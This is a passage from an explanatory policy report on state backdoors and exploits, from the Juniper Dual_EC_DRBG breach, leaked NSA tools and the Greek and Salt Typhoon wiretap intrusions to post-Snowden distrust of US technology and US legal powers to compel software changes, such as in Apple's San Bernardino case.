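Someone also added a password that gave anyone who entered it full control of a device. Checkoway and colleagues found that the password was added before an April 2013 release. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) dates the change to 2014, citing people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. The earlier date is probably right because it comes from the software Juniper released, though the hackers may also have broken in again in 2014.

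To test the VPN attack, Checkoway's team bought a NetScreen device and installed a version of the software with a Q whose d they knew. They set up three kinds of VPN connection, recorded the traffic and decrypted each connection using only its own packets. In the older version of the connection protocol, an eavesdropper might also have to guess a password that the two sides shared, and one rarely used mode stopped the attack altogether. The shared password gave no protection against the attack in the newer version. The test proves that the intruders could have read customers' traffic if they could intercept it and knew their own d, but it cannot show whose traffic they read.

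### The disclosure of December 2015

In October 2013, a month after the Bullrun stories, Juniper had reassured its customers that ScreenOS used its own points and passed the algorithm's output through X9.31. By then the devices were using the intruders' Q, and X9.31 had not run for five years. A government-accredited laboratory had also certified ScreenOS on the mistaken basis that it used X9.31.

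On December 17, 2015, Juniper announced that a code review had found unauthorised code and urged customers to update their devices. The announcement didn't mention Dual_EC_DRBG. Outside researchers compared the old and repaired versions and saw that a long number had changed. ImperialViolet recorded at the time that the number sat next to the constants of a standard elliptic curve, and that an error message in the same code referred to an elliptic-curve random-number generator. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT said it had found the hidden password within six hours.

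Juniper said it had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, according to Fortune (2015). This was little reassurance, because an eavesdropper who only records and decrypts traffic leaves no trace on the device. Juniper warned that customers could not tell whether anyone had read their VPN traffic.

Juniper's first repair restored the original Q and left Dual_EC_DRBG in place. The update would have restored access for anyone who knew the original d. Juniper agreed to remove the algorithm only after the press had covered the researchers' findings, and announced the removal in 2016.

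### Who wanted the algorithm, and who changed the lock

Bloomberg reported that the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, had insisted on Dual_EC_DRBG and made some future contracts depend on it. Its sources were a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees who took part in the decision or heard about it from people who did. They said Juniper's engineers knew that some experts considered the algorithm a backdoor but added it to satisfy a large customer. Their account is consistent with an October 2020 Reuters report, republished by Claims Journal, that Juniper told a researcher in 2016 it had installed the algorithm because of a "customer requirement".

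Juniper's own explanation, in a July 2020 letter to Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, was that it relied heavily on NIST's standards and that other large American companies had also used the algorithm (Juniper Networks, 2020). But like RSA, Juniper could have met the standard with a faster generator, and its own Q would not have qualified for federal certification. Matthew Green, one of Checkoway's co-authors, also noticed that Juniper's public certification documents listed X9.31 and left out Dual_EC_DRBG (Green, in *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming*, 2021). A company that adds an algorithm to comply with a standard would normally want the certificate to mention it. The account of pressure from the Pentagon is therefore more convincing, though it comes from anonymous sources and does not explain why the Pentagon would accept a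 Q that the NSA hadn't chosen. The NSA may in fact have chosen Q, or known its d, but Juniper has never said how it generated Q.

Bloomberg identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group that security firms link to the Chinese government. Juniper had noticed a break-in in 2012 and learned that hackers had stolen ScreenOS's source code from an engineer's computer, but it took this for ordinary theft of trade secrets. It did not realise that the hackers had returned shortly afterwards and reached the server where it prepared new releases. When it noticed another intrusion in 2014, it again thought that the hackers wanted only company secrets.

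Two people told Reuters in 2020 that investigators blamed the Chinese government, and another told CyberScoop in January 2021 that the methods also pointed to the Chinese government (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help*). Juniper has publicly blamed only a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit". China's foreign ministry objected to accusations without conclusive evidence and called the United States a thief crying thief. The attribution to China is plausible, and several reporters obtained it independently, but the US government had published no finding when the CyberScoop article appeared, and nobody has published the technical evidence. Nobody has publicly identified a victim either. Green guessed that it was the Office of Personnel Management, the US agency that lost millions of federal employees' records in a breach disclosed in 2015, but he compared guessing to throwing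 darts.

Members of Congress sought answers from both Juniper and the NSA. Wyden and 15 colleagues from both parties wrote to the company in June 2020. *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Wyden's office, says that Juniper had promised a full investigation but never publicly accounted for the incident. In reply, Juniper confirmed that it had removed the algorithm and said it opposed backdoors, but it did not name the customer or explain where Q came from. Reuters reported that Juniper had also told Congress it never investigated why it installed the algorithm.

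*Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch, lists seven questions that Wyden and others put to the NSA in January 2021. They asked whether the agency had known that Dual_EC_DRBG contained a backdoor when it submitted the algorithm to NIST, and whether it had asked Juniper to use points different from the published ones. They also asked for a "lessons learned" report on the algorithm, which NSA officials had told Wyden's staff in 2018 that the agency had written. By 2020 the NSA was telling his staff that it could not find the report.

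The missing report concerned an intrusion into equipment that the Pentagon itself used, and the NSA had described the report to a member of its congressional oversight committee two years earlier. Either the agency kept poor track of what it had learned, or it didn't want Congress to read the report.

### Exploits that leaked or went on sale

Juniper's intruders altered a backdoor so that they could use it themselves. Outsiders have also gained the access Americans had by stealing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to get into a computer. Unlike the secret d, an exploit usually works for anyone who has a copy.

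In August 2016 the Shadow Brokers, who later leaked the NSA's note on fast16, began releasing hacking tools that they said came from the Equation Group. Security companies use that name for a team widely believed to belong to the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were. They offered the full collection to the highest bidder, then published the last large batch themselves in April 2017. That batch included EternalBlue, which could take over a Windows computer across a network without its user doing anything.

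On May 12, 2017, less than a month later, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread, encrypting files and demanding payment. Europol counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries, and British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. The US government blamed North Korea. In June, a program called NotPetya used leaked NSA exploits to spread from Ukraine to companies across the world. The United States and Britain attributed it to the Russian military. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) puts the damage from each attack in the billions of dollars. A former White House official estimated the damage from NotPetya alone at more than $10 billion.

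The NSA was only partly responsible for that damage. Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak, but many victims had not installed it. NotPetya also stole passwords to reach patched computers. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had warned Microsoft after learning that its tools had been stolen, but also that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years before the warning. Microsoft could have fixed the flaw during those years if it had known about it.

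A trusted employee can also sell the tools. In October 2025 Peter Williams, the Australian former general manager of Trenchant, pleaded guilty in a US court to stealing trade secrets. Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the United States and its closest allies. According to the Justice Department, Williams took at least eight components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker that advertised the Russian government as a customer. He received about $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, and prosecutors put his employer's loss at $35 million.

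Michael Hayden's test for "nobody but us" was whether an adversary had the computing power to exploit a flaw. In the Trenchant case, the Russians got exploits through a website that offered to pay for them and one manager at a contractor who was willing to sell. They needed neither that computing power nor a spy inside an intelligence agency.

### Tools copied from their own attacks

An adversary can also learn about a tool by being attacked with it. Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) reports that the Chinese espionage group Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA-linked backdoor, on March 31, 2016. This was more than four months before the Shadow Brokers released anything and a year before they released DoublePulsar. The first known target was in Hong Kong, and an hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. The group's version seemed newer than the leaked one, so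 it probably didn't come from the same theft.

Symantec could not say how Buckeye had obtained the NSA's tools but thought the group might have rebuilt them from captured network traffic. Lechtik and Grossman (2019), of the security firm Check Point, found more evidence for this in *UPSynergy*. Buckeye's program for installing the backdoor contained fixed values that a computer would normally generate afresh for each connection, as though a programmer had copied them from recorded traffic. Buckeye had also found another previously unknown Windows flaw to make the attack work on newer systems. The NSA already had a tool for those systems, so a group with access to the NSA's collection would not have needed to find the flaw. Lechtik and Grossman think the most likely source was a Chinese computer that the NSA attacked while Buckeye was monitoring it.

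This is an inference from the code, and Symantec did not rule out that Buckeye got the tool from a poorly secured server or a disloyal insider. If the inference is right, the NSA gave Buckeye a working example by using the tool. Buckeye then improved on it. Microsoft learned of the second flaw only when Symantec reported it in September 2018, and patched it the following March. By then somebody had also used Buckeye's tools against targets in Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam.

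Check Point's *Jian* describes an earlier case. In 2014 another Chinese group, APT31, cloned an Equation Group tool that gave an attacker more control over a Windows computer they had already entered. APT31 used the clone from at least 2015 until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. The American defence contractor Lockheed Martin had reported the clone to Microsoft, which suggests that APT31 may have used it against an American target. For at least two years, both governments' hackers could apparently exploit the same Windows flaw, and leaving it unpatched protected Chinese operations as well as American ones.

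Dual_EC_DRBG is better protected against this kind of copying, because somebody who knows d only has to listen and sends the target nothing it could record and study. In this respect, the design is well suited to "nobody but us", unlike an ordinary exploit.

### Wiretapping systems in the wrong hands

Telephone companies have equipment that lets the police, with legal permission, listen to a suspect's calls. An intruder who gains control of it doesn't have to build a way to intercept calls. The Greek case shows how intruders can take over this kind of system anywhere, including in the United States. It is not an example of a rival taking over access that the United States had planted, because the intruders were probably American.

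During the 2004 Olympics and for months afterwards, somebody tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone Greece's network. The victims included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, peace activists and a US embassy employee. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) describes the interception system for Vodafone's telephone exchanges, which came from the Swedish company Ericsson. One part of the system copied calls and sent the copies to the police. The other managed tap requests and kept a list of them, so an auditor could compare the taps in operation with those a court had approved.

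The first part had arrived with a software upgrade, but Vodafone wasn't using it and had not bought the second. The intruders wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code to switch the first part on directly, and they stored the list of targets in a hidden area of memory. When a targeted phone made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the call to one of 14 prepaid phones. The intruders also changed the exchange so that it stopped logging what they did if they typed an ordinary command followed by six spaces.

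The eavesdroppers gave themselves away by accident on January 24, 2005, when they updated their software and some customers' text messages stopped arriving. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why, and in March Ericsson found the code. Vodafone removed it within days, which warned the eavesdroppers before the police could trace their phones. The Greek privacy regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

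Prevelakis and Spinellis could not tell who was responsible. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) makes a strong case that it was the NSA, with help from the CIA. Greek investigators found that someone had moved the SIM card from one of the prepaid phones into a phone registered to the US embassy, and traced more than 40 calls between that phone and the embassy. NSA documents from Snowden's files show that the agency had broken into Greek telephone companies in preparation for the Olympics. A former US intelligence official told the Intercept that the Greek government had approved the taps to protect the Games, and that the NSA promised to remove them afterwards but switched them back on. The claim about Greek approval depends on anonymous sources. In 2015 Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA officer who had worked at the embassy, and a prosecutor later proposed trying him for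 spying, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. Two former NSA leaders refused to discuss the matter with the Intercept but did not deny it.

The Intercept also describes a secret 2012 NSA presentation about exploiting foreign countries' lawful-intercept systems. The presentation named Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest and listed about 60 ways to recognise data from the makers of such systems. The agency therefore knew how valuable these systems were to a foreign spy. The United States had its own, because a 1994 law requires American telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps.

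In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon had broken into American telecommunications companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The following month the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that hackers linked to China had copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The hackers had also stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The White House counted nine affected American companies by the end of December. In August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached at least 200 American organisations and had targets in 80 countries.

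These figures cover the whole campaign, only part of which concerned wiretapping. Nothing in the official statements suggests that the hackers first got in through the intercept systems, and they could have stolen call records without using those systems. But a list of wiretap requests is unusually valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can show which of its agents the FBI is watching. In that case, the harm fell on American counterintelligence, which the wiretaps were meant to support.

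In December 2024, US officials advised people to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. The FBI had warned for years that such encryption would hide criminals from the police.

### How much of the defence survives

Supporters of "nobody but us" can fairly object that most of these cases do not test its strongest version. EternalBlue worked for anyone with a copy, and the Greek intercept system worked for anyone who could alter the exchange. Only Dual_EC_DRBG depended on a secret number, d, that an outsider had no practical way to calculate. If the NSA kept the d for its own points, nobody is known to have stolen it in the twenty years since NIST published the standard.

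Juniper also told Wyden that the algorithm "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Green told CyberScoop that this was technically true, because the hackers did not use the algorithm to break into Juniper's network, but that the statement obscured what they did once inside. Hackers who could alter the source code could have planted something else, and somebody did plant a hidden password. But using the password left a small record on the device that an intruder had to delete, and outsiders found the password within hours of starting to look. Replacing Q required only a new number and a new test answer, left the random numbers looking normal, and let the intruders eavesdrop without touching a customer's device. Checkoway and colleagues note that adding such access to software without an existing weakness usually takes much larger changes, which reviewers are more likely to notice.

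Keeping the key secret protected Juniper's customers from anyone who tried to use the original backdoor, but not from someone who could replace it. To prevent that, the designers of such a system would have to protect the source code of every product that contains it as carefully as the NSA protects its keys, and commercial companies do not usually have that kind of security.

The benefits are harder to assess. Reuters reported that supporters of special access credit it with vital intelligence from abroad, including terrorists' communications. If the NSA knew the d for Juniper's original Q, it might have read the VPN traffic of foreign governments and companies for four years, and the public would probably not know. The CIA's achievements with Crypto AG remained mostly secret for decades. A list of known cases therefore overrepresents failures. But agencies and companies hide failures as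 well. Juniper's customers waited three years to learn of the new Q, Symantec published its findings on Buckeye three years after the first attack, and the public still does not know who lost what in the Juniper breach.

The NSA seems to have taken some of this seriously. Three former intelligence officials told Reuters that, before seeking a backdoor, the agency must now weigh the consequences and arrange for some kind of warning if an adversary finds and manipulates it. The NSA refused to give Wyden's office even the gist of the rules. Schneier (2020), in *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*, cautioned that much in the Reuters report was unsubstantiated. He agreed that the agency should keep specific procedures secret but argued that a democracy is entitled to know the general ones. The reported rules would at least improve on the Juniper case,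 in which nobody is known to have warned customers while the intruders' Q was in use. They would also mean that the NSA still seeks such access and accepts that others may exploit it. A former senior official confirmed this, telling Reuters that special access was too valuable to give up.

The intelligence the agency gains may justify that risk for Washington, but Juniper's foreign customers bore part of the risk and got none of the intelligence. In its letter to Wyden, Juniper presented itself as an American alternative to the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. If the press reports about APT 5 are right, a customer who had chosen NetScreen to avoid Chinese surveillance was exposed to it anyway, through an algorithm Juniper had added at the US Defense Department's request.

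## Foreign distrust of US technology, 2013 to 2026

Juniper's customers learned too late that intruders had altered their firewalls. Customers who read the Snowden stories in 2013 could at least switch to other suppliers. If enough of them did, the lost sales might give the US government a reason not to tamper with American products.

### Forecasts of lost sales

The best-known forecast came in August 2013 from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that lobbies on technology policy. ITIF (2013) estimated that American cloud companies could lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion by 2016. The lower figure is based on competitors taking about 10 percent of the American companies' foreign market, and the higher one on 20 percent. These shares were guesses, made two months after the first leak.

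The market research firm Forrester replied that the loss could reach $180 billion. Its paper *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* started from ITIF's $35 billion and added $10 billion for American customers who would avoid American providers abroad. The other $135 billion would be lost by non-American companies, on the theory that customers would come to fear spying by every government. Forrester's analyst called this scenario "probably unrealistic".

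In 2015 Forrester re-estimated the American loss at $47 billion over three years. Forrester's *PRISM’s Business Impact* presents this as evidence that the first forecasts were too high, yet $47 billion is more than ITIF's top estimate. ITIF counted only cloud computing, while Forrester included outsourcing. According to *NSA scandal damage only 47 billion* (2015), a news story reposted on a blog, Forrester put the loss in cloud services and platforms at just over $500 million for 2014 to 2016. If the repost is accurate, and both organisations meant roughly the same thing by "cloud", even ITIF's lower forecast was about forty times too high. The story also says that 26 percent of the companies polled had pulled back some data, and that 34 percent of those moving data, or about 9 percent of all the companies polled, gave fear of intelligence agencies as a reason.

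All these figures are estimates of lost sales. Market shares are easier to measure, and they show no lasting move away from American providers. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European companies' share of their home cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and then stayed there. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70 percent of that market. The series starts too late to show losses in the first years after the leaks, and the American share might have grown faster had the leaks not happened. Recent worldwide figures are a poorer guide to European opinion. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the same three companies took 67 percent of a $143 billion market in the second quarter of 2026, but the German article *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) warns that suppliers rarely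 publish European results and that the AI boom, mostly in the United States, could hide a shift.

Investors were not very worried either. Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015), in *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, studied 27 cases in which the press linked a listed company to NSA or British surveillance. They used the previous 150 trading days to estimate how each company's shares usually moved with the market, then compared the predicted and actual returns around the day of the story. By the end of that day, the shares were on average 0.52 percent lower than predicted. A day later the figure was 0.40 percent, which chance could explain. The sample is small, and 11 of the 27 cases fell on just two days, so they are not really independent. The study also used three-day windows, which are too short to show the effect of customers leaving when their contracts end.

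### Boeing, Verizon and Cisco

*Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (Castro and McQuinn 2015), a later ITIF report that argues for surveillance reform, has the most detailed list of losses. It attributes most of the losses to the NSA more firmly than the evidence supports.

The German government's decision to drop Verizon is the strongest case because the government stated its reason. In June 2014 the interior ministry said it would let Verizon's contract for government internet services expire, citing the ties that the NSA affair had revealed between foreign intelligence agencies and companies. Germany's own foreign intelligence service had co-owned Crypto AG for more than twenty years, so the government knew how such arrangements work and had good reason to avoid becoming the target of one.

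In December 2013 Brazil chose the Swedish company Saab over Boeing for 36 fighter jets, an order worth about $4.5 billion. An unnamed Brazilian official told Reuters that Boeing lost the deal because of the NSA affair. The government publicly credited the Swedish plane's performance and cost and Saab's willingness to share technology. Both explanations may be true, since the leaks about NSA spying on President Rousseff's communications came out during the final months of a long competition. Nobody had accused Boeing of putting backdoors in its products, so if the spying decided the matter, Brazil was punishing the United States through a company that had no part in it.

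*Is Edward Snowden Hurting U.S. Business?* (Javers, 2013) reported that November that Cisco was one of the first companies to say publicly that the disclosures had hurt its sales. Cisco expected quarterly revenue to fall by roughly 10 percent, according to Business Insider's *New Report Shows Edward Snowden Is Seriously Damaging U.S. Tech Firms*. Castro and McQuinn blame reports that the NSA had put surveillance tools in Cisco's equipment, but those reports came after Cisco's warning. Der Spiegel published the NSA's catalogue of such tools about six weeks after the warning, and the photograph of NSA staff with a Cisco box appeared only in May 2014. Cisco's chief executive said only that the NSA was "a factor in China".

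China had other motives. Its central government's approved purchasing list had 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none in 2014, but the United States had also shut out the Chinese equipment maker Huawei over suspected backdoors. Castro and McQuinn themselves describe some of China's barriers as partly a response to that exclusion.

The weakest example is Salesforce, an American cloud company that lost a German insurer as a customer and then reported a quarterly loss of $124 million, but it had just spent about $2.5 billion on another company, and its revenue that quarter was about a third higher than a year earlier. Servint, a small web host, may have suffered more in proportion to its size, as foreign customers fell from 60 percent of its business to nearly 30 percent.

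### The European court cases

EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it. The European Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, so companies don't have to arrange separate safeguards. In 2000 it did so for American companies that promised to follow principles called Safe Harbour. After the PRISM stories, Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to a country where the NSA could get it.

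The European Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbour in October 2015. It held that a law giving the authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy, and it objected that Europeans had no legal remedy. The Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, with an ombudsman in the US State Department to handle complaints. The court struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020. It examined Section 702 itself and found that the law did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsman could not bind the intelligence agencies.

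Neither judgment stopped companies from sending data under standard contracts, which the court allowed if the sender checked that the destination's law would not undermine the contracts' protections. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Facebook's owner, Meta, €1.2 billion for relying on such contracts. This fine follows from US surveillance law much more directly than Boeing's lost order does.

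The Commission adopted a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It relies on the 2022 executive order that requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and on a new US body that reviews foreigners' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament who sits on the board of France's data protection authority, challenged the framework in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the new body was not independent and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior approval.

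The EU's General Court dismissed Latombe's case on September 3, 2025. It accepted review after the fact as sufficient and assessed American law as it stood in 2023, so it did not consider later changes in Washington. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31 (Digital Policy Alert, *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*). In *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, Nash (2025) considers the framework politically fragile even after its first victory. The framework relies on an executive order, which a president can revoke at any time.

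Schrems's campaign group, noyb, sees another weakness. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework, need not be independent of the president. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (noyb, 2026) argues that this has major implications for transfers, because EU law expects independent supervision. The American and European officials who run the framework disagreed at a conference that November, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). The privacy group EPIC has also sued for the secret court ruling of March 2026 that renewed Section 702's certifications, which would help outsiders judge the safeguards. The ruling is long past its release date, according to *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for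 release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026).

The threat of losing a data-transfer framework gives the US government a commercial reason to negotiate. Ferracane (2023) found that the Commission's adequacy decisions increased digital trade, largely because of the decisions covering the United States. The lawsuits, however, concern compelled access. A European judge can forbid Facebook to send data to California, but that does not stop an agency from tapping a cable or tampering with a router.

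### Encrypted links and customers' own keys

American companies could protect the data on their cables by encrypting it. Google sped up a project to encrypt traffic between its data centres in June 2013, months before the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying that traffic. Yahoo finished encrypting its links at the end of March 2014, and Microsoft promised to do the same by the end of that year. More than 90 percent of the companies in Forrester's 2015 survey said the leaks had led to more use of encryption.

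Encryption of this kind makes secret copying much less useful. It has no effect on a Section 702 directive, because the company holds the keys and can decrypt the data it hands over. The change therefore pushed the agencies from taking data without the company's knowledge towards asking for it under a legal order, which the company can at least contest. Forrester's analyst had recommended in 2013 that customers keep their own keys. That works for stored files, but a service that processes text usually needs it unencrypted.

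### Sovereign clouds and office software

By 2025 Europeans also worried that Washington could switch off a service. In February President Trump imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and in May the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. That month the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which had started its switch earlier, finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's system.

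The older worry about US government access to data remained. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order a company under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, even if the data is stored in Europe. In June 2025, a French senate inquiry asked a Microsoft executive under oath whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach the US government without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

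On June 3, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) gives two main reasons for the proposal: a shortage of computing capacity and dependence on foreign providers. It also mentions American pressure on the EU to weaken its digital rules. Under the proposal, public bodies would sort their cloud services into four levels of assurance. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that, because of the CLOUD Act, no US provider could legally meet the standards for sensitive work.

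The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would change less than this suggests. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects it to preserve the status quo and estimates that about 70 percent of public-sector activities would fall in the lowest level. The second level would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the big American companies, and the third could allow foreign control from countries the Commission approves. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, sets out the opposite view, held by an American-backed industry association.

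In a sovereign cloud, a European company typically runs an American company's software in Europe. If the arrangement is sound, the American company can hand over little customer data when the US government orders it to. But the software and its updates still come from the United States, so most of the risk of a planted weakness remains.

Europe's dependence became more obvious later in June, when a US export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced AI models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that almost no state besides the United States and China can build comparable models, because those two control about 90 percent of the computing power involved. They recommend running models on domestic machines and keeping open-weight models in reserve.

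### Nvidia's H20 and location checks

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI processors, to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers under US export limits. Washington had blocked its sale in April and relented in July. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited American lawmakers who wanted tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who, it said, had claimed that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely.

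Senator Tom Cotton had in fact introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, which would require export-controlled chips to include a way to verify their location within six months of the bill becoming law. The White House's AI plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring such checks. Congress did not pass the bill that year.

A location check can work by timing how long a chip takes to answer a challenge from a server at a known place. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key and sends it back. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have been busy. The check can show roughly where a chip is without giving anyone access to the data on it. A remote off switch, by contrast, would give whoever could send the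 signal control of the customer's machine.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and in an August statement its security chief opposed adding off switches, citing the failure of the Clipper chip. The denial is credible, but a company can only vouch for what it knows, and Juniper had also reassured its customers while its product contained an intruder's code. In December Nvidia confirmed that it had built location software that customers could choose to install. China had a commercial motive for its accusation, because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and it soon discouraged them from buying the H20. But the proposal in Congress made the accusation easy to believe and, like Clipper, damaged trust in a product before anyone had built the feature.

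### Has the lost business deterred backdoors?

Distrust has changed how companies behave. Before 2013 a company could help the government in secret and expect the secret to last, but since then it has had to consider how foreign customers would react. Nvidia, for example, publicly fought location checks before they were law. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that without Snowden's disclosures, Apple could have quietly helped the government and nobody would have known. That is speculation about one company, but it fits the general pattern.

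The government has shown much less sign of restraint. The number of Section 702 targets roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2025, and in 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help with this surveillance. Agencies may have shown restraint in secret, since deciding against a backdoor leaves no evidence. But the costs fell on companies, which could not make that decision. Cisco lost orders and the Irish regulator fined Meta, while the NSA kept the intelligence.

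Customers also could not reward the companies that resisted. Yahoo had fought its directives in secret, yet it appeared on the PRISM slide with the other companies. Customers who distrust companies because of their nationality treat one that fights an order the same as one that volunteers. This distrust probably deters companies from helping willingly, but it has much less effect on an agency that can compel them or act without their knowledge.

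## US power to make companies change their software, 2003 to 2026

When a company keeps no readable copy of its customers' messages, officials who want those messages can try to make the company change its product. No American statute clearly grants or denies a general power to do this. The government has relied on a court-procedure law from 1789, surveillance statutes that require companies to assist, and orders the public has never seen.

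### What telephone companies have to build

The U.S. Congress' *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA, imposes the clearest duty to build in wiretapping capability. Telephone carriers must be able to isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to the government without the customer noticing. Equipment manufacturers must supply the features carriers need to do this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, the law was meant to keep surveillance workable as telephone networks became digital and wireless. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duties to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

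CALEA has three important limits. It doesn't authorize law enforcement agencies to require a specific design or prohibit a feature. It exempts "information services", which include electronic messaging and online storage. And a carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. Louis Freeh, then director of the FBI, told a congressional hearing that companies only had to hand over the bits, and that it was "my problem" if the bits were encrypted.

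CALEA's limit on designs begins "This subchapter does not authorize", so Congress did not grant the power to require specific designs under CALEA, but it did not expressly forbid it under other laws. In 2016 the Justice Department and Apple disagreed about whether an older law could provide that power.

### The All Writs Act

That older law is the All Writs Act, which Congress passed in 1789. It lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Courts use it to fill gaps in other statutes. In a court brief, Apple (2016) gives the example of a statute that lets a judge call a prisoner as a witness but does not cover where the prisoner sleeps if the testimony takes two days. The judge can use the Act to decide.

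The leading case on private companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business and had permission to record the numbers dialled from two telephones. The company gave the FBI some information but refused to lease it the lines needed to install the recording devices discreetly. The justices held, five to four, that a court could order the company to help.

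Judges have since drawn three factors from that decision: how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order would impose, and whether the government needs the help. All three favored the government. The suspects were using the telephone company's lines, and the company was a regulated utility that already used the same devices to check bills and detect fraud. The government would pay it for a small amount of work, and the FBI could not install the devices discreetly without a leased line.

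### Microphones in cars

The FBI tested a different law, the federal wiretap statute, in a case that reached the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in 2003. A company provided emergency and roadside assistance through equipment in its customers' cars. To help find a stolen car, it could open a telephone connection and hear what people inside were saying. The FBI used the statute to make the company do this to a suspect, and the company objected.

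The court ruled for the company by two votes to one. The wiretap statute requires an interception to cause "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service, and while the FBI was listening, the driver could not use the system to call for help.

Apple later cited the case as one in which the court rejected an attempt to turn a car's equipment into a listening device. That is accurate, but the judges accepted that the statute covered the company and objected because the surveillance disabled the service. Their reasoning would give little protection to customers whose product kept working normally while it was used to spy on them.

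### What the FBI wanted Apple to write

In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife shot and killed 14 people and injured 22 others in San Bernardino, California. Both died in a gun battle with police. The FBI recovered an iPhone 5C that Farook's employer, the county, had issued to him. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone but didn't have the passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses.

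On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* without first hearing from Apple. She told Apple to disable the iPhone's automatic erasing, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically instead of by hand, and remove any delay the software added between guesses. The iPhone's hardware would still need about 80 milliseconds for each guess, so a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes, or all million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

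The suggested method was a software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory and leave the installed operating system and Farook's data unchanged. Apple would build the phone's unique identifier into the file so that it worked on no other device. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI guessed the passcode remotely. It could also propose another method and state its costs. This backdoor was much narrower than a weakened standard used in thousands of products.

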